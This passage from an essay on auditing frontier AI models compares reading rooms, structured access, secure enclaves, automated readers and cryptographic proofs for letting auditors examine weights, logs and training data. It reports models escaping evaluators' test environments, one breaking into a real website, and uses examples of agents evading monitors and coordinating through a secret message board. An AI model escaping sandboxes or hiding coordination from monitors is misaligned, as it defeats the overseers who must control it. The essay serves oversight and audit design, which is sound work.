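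The room has to be as isolated as its operators think it is. OpenAI (2026) described two cases from July in which its models went beyond the test environments of outside evaluators. In one, Irregular, a security testing company, mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, and a model registered accounts with outside services. OpenAI did not report that any of its own secrets leaked, but an accidental connection like Irregular's could also let records out. Before an audit starts, someone should test the room by trying to send a harmless file out of it.

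### Structured access

With structured access, the auditor sends queries through a software interface, and the developer's servers run them and return limited answers. The classifiers that METR wants to run over training data could work this way. In the monitoring example, the auditor could ask how many transcripts contain a command that changes network settings, and receive the count and ten randomly chosen matches.

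However, an auditor could piece together a secret from many small answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one value from a million, so an auditor who could ask anything about the training code could discover a secret setting without opening a file. Hurel and colleagues recommend interfaces that allow only the queries an evaluation needs, along with reviews of query patterns. They make the developer responsible for these reviews, which would show the developer what the auditor suspects. Having a neutral party review the queries instead would avoid that problem.

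Hurel and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that nobody can tell whether the data include any particular record. If the monitor missed attempts in 1,300 transcripts, an error of ten either way would hardly affect the audit. But because the noise doesn't hide patterns across thousands of records, it would protect one user's conversation much better than it would protect the developer's method of training agents.

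The auditor also has to trust the developer's answers. A dishonest developer could search an edited copy of the logs or query a different model, and the auditor would see only a plausible number.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is hardware that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what is inside. Outsiders can also verify which program it is running, through a process called attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who has inspected the program can then check that its hash matches the signed one.

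*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves. The developer and the auditor would load the model, the test code and the questions into the enclave, run the test, and publish the signed result in a public registry. But benchmarks show only a model's answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that auditors also need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks.

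Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, has since designed an enclave audit that does this and tested it on a platform from Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's site, describes the work.

#### An enclave audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model hides its plans to leave a test environment. The auditor has 1,000 secret questions and a probe that looks for signs of deception in the model's activations. An audit on Pour Demain's pattern could run as follows:

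1. The auditor supplies the questions and the test code, and the developer supplies the weights and the software that runs the model. Each side can hide its own data from the other, but both must approve the program that combines them.
2. The enclave starts the program and the chip signs its hash. Both sides check that it matches the program they approved, and only then send their encrypted data.
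3. The program computes a hash of the weights as it loads them. The auditor compares this with a hash that the developer handed over when it saved the checkpoint.
4. The program takes only the measurements that both sides have allowed.
5. An export filter checks each result against agreed rules on type and size, and keeps a record of what it releases.
6. The auditor receives the scores, with signed evidence of which program and weights produced them. The weights never leave the enclave.

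Pour Demain's design allows four kinds of internal measurement. The auditor can record activations, or change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the auditor can see which parts processed each token. The auditor can also measure input gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

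Export rules matter because raw activations are far larger than the conclusions an auditor draws from them. At two bytes per activation, a model with 60 layers and 8,000 activations per layer produces nearly a megabyte for every token. If the answers to the 1,000 questions averaged 100 tokens, the activations would fill about 96 gigabytes, while one score per question would take a few kilobytes. A filter that released only the scores would give a rival very little to copy. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, proposes a similar export system to limit how much an auditor could extract.

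The hash in step 3 shows that the enclave loaded the file the developer had named. It doesn't show that customers use the same model, or that the checkpoint came from the run under audit. The developer could show that customers use the same model by also serving them from enclaves that attest to their weights. Anthropic has described a related system, confidential inference, as part of its plans to protect its models' weights.

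#### What it costs and whom to trust

Pour Demain tried the measurement tools on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent with the tools attached.

These percentages leave out the delay caused by the tools, which force the processors to run the model more slowly. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tools and 2.168 seconds with the tools in an enclave. The audit would take nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tools. That delay is acceptable for a few thousand questions. Both organisations have a stake in the design, so an outside group should repeat the measurements.

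Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever runs the machine, and their own reading of the program. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that enclaves make attacks harder but lack security certifications and are "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. This matters most when one side hosts the audit. If the developer hosts it, the weights stay on its own premises, but it might be able to read the auditor's questions or falsify the result. The weights are at risk if the auditor is the host. A host with no stake in the result would have less reason to attack either side.

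The first reported use on a leading developer's proprietary model shows the hosting problem. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside organisations would test a Gemini model with questions that Google couldn't see. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's own cloud. The test keeps the questions out of Google's training data if Google is honest or the enclaves are secure. ANSSI's warning would apply if Google were determined to get the questions.

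The pilot still improved on an earlier trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which Anthropic supplied an open model in place of its own. OpenMined makes the software used in both tests, so it also has an interest in their success. The pilot used fixed sets of questions and Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, so it is weak evidence of how well enclaves would work in a months-long investigation of a flagship model.

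### An auditor in a box

An enclave can also hold a program that reads records in the auditor's place. In a proposal called the "auditor in a box", that program includes an open-weight language model. The developer and the auditor sign a plan that fixes which records the model reads, what instructions it follows and what answer it may release. The answer can be as short as a yes or a no. One such answer a week would release at most 52 bits from the enclave in a year, fewer than eight characters of ordinary text. The proposal's designers have released a basic prototype.

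In the monitoring example, the model could read all one million transcripts and release only the number in which the monitor missed an escape attempt. The auditor would not read any transcripts, so they would not remember anything from them that a rival could use.

The number could be badly wrong, though. Suppose 1,300 transcripts contain a missed attempt, and the model flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of the rest. The count would be about 11,200, nearly nine times the true figure, and only about one in ten flagged transcripts would be a real case. With a yes-or-no answer, the developer would fail the audit even with a perfect monitor. The auditor therefore has to read a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts to correct the count, which brings back some of the exposure the box was meant to avoid.

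The proposal lets a developer appeal by giving the model extra context for a flagged record. The proposal also has to guard against manipulation, because anyone can download an open-weight model and practise misleading it. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but one side would then have to trust a model it couldn't inspect.

An automated reader also misses whatever nobody thought to ask about. Auditors who wrote their questions before the attack on Hugging Face might have asked whether any agent left its test environment, but probably not whether agents had set up a secret message board to share out the work. A person who came across the first few messages would have kept reading, but a program that can only answer yes or no can't flag something strange that the questions didn't cover.

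The box also can't detect whether the developer has withheld records. The proposal therefore still needs human auditors with wide access, who return from time to time to write new questions and check that the live logs still reach the box. Between these audits, the box is useful for repeating a known check every week.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, the developer turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. A false calculation would almost certainly fail the check. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor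 learns nothing else about the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a system called zkLLM would take 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on November 2. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another new system, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs to training. The table compares their results.

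| System | Largest model tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as cited in *DiFR* | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
| VerInf, as cited by Infobae | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens on one Nvidia H100 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one processor |
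| zkLLMPoT (training) | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for a 512-token check |

FlashProve is the most advanced of these for a developer with secret weights, because it hides the weights and has worked on the largest model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. Preparing a model takes 39 minutes, and one preparation covers about 16 million requests. Producing the proofs uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the same model normally. That would be practical for a sample of a developer's replies, but not for all its traffic.

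According to Solberg, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. It also works on a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating. To use exact proofs, a developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers.

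Sable can check an entire reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including any random choices the model made. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. Its auditor checks only one path through the network, in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof discloses the weights along that path.

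An auditor could use these proofs to confirm that the public gets the model that passed an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, names this as a benefit of such systems. The proofs could also expose forged logs. At Sable's speed and price, proving 3,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each would take about four days on one processor and cost about $230. This would work only if the agents had run on the whole-number version from the start, and a real frontier model would cost more. The proofs would show that the surviving transcripts were genuine, but they couldn't reveal that the developer had deleted others.

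Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Proving every 512-token piece of a training run on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take one machine about 290,000 years at zkLLMPoT's speed for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could at best check a small random sample of the training steps.

### Which method suits which record

If auditors can state their question in advance, a program can often answer it without showing anyone the record. Otherwise, a person has to read the record.

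| Record | Most suitable method | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed tests in an enclave | Whether customers get the same weights |
| Internal evaluations and the auditor's own test questions | An enclave that hides the questions from one side and the weights from the other | Whether the questions test the right thing |
| Logs, to count a known behaviour | Structured access or an automated reader, with a sample for people to check | Missing logs and behaviour nobody asked about |
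| Logs, to find out what went wrong | A reading room | What the auditor remembers |
| Training data and environments | Structured access | What the answers reveal about the developer's methods |
| Source code and training recipes | A reading room, for only the parts that the question requires | What the auditor remembers |
| Security documents | A reading room, or a test of the defences themselves | Weaknesses that the auditor remembers until the developer repairs them |

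Enclaves are therefore most useful for weights, which would be dangerous to leak but which no auditor needs to read. They help much less with code, because an auditor usually has to understand how a monitor works before deciding what to test. None of these methods replaces interviews. An engineer may mention that her team switched off an alert because it went off too often, and auditors who didn't know the alert existed would not have known to search for it.

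A developer could also misuse the technology to narrow an audit. It might offer an enclave with four approved measurements, then refuse access to logs and staff because it had already given "white-box access". Such access can't show whether a monitor works.

### What the RUSI taskforce recommends

Hurel and colleagues' report, from RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, treats technical controls as one of three layers. To prevent model theft, it recommends enclaves and systems that block exports, along with session logs and security screening for staff, and contract terms that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. Developers would be responsible for the technical controls and would share responsibility for the contracts with auditors. Auditors would have to pass a check of their own security before getting access.

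The taskforce recommends different controls when the danger is that someone learns enough to build a similar model: narrow interfaces, access only for people who need it, a ban on collecting outputs in a form suited to distillation, and "IP non-compete clauses". That last phrase could mean a competing-use ban, which would fill a gap in the published terms of today's audits, or a ban on working for rivals, which California would probably not enforce against individual auditors. Contracts should be explicit about which ban is intended.

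The taskforce's wider programme has three parts:

- Developers, auditors and governments should agree on common names for levels of access, perhaps Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, and on which level each type of evaluation needs.
- They should develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. Auditors would ask only for what their question requires, and developers would make it technically hard to extract more. Both would agree in advance on how to report leaks and dangerous discoveries.
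- They should collect evidence from real audits on which threats occur and which controls work, share information about incidents, and revise the risk ratings accordingly.

The common names would save time in negotiations, but the evidence matters more, because the taskforce's ratings rest mainly on published research and expert opinion. There are no public figures yet on how often auditors leak records or which controls prevent leaks. Without those figures, a developer can measure how much an enclave slows a test, but not how much safer the enclave is than a locked room.
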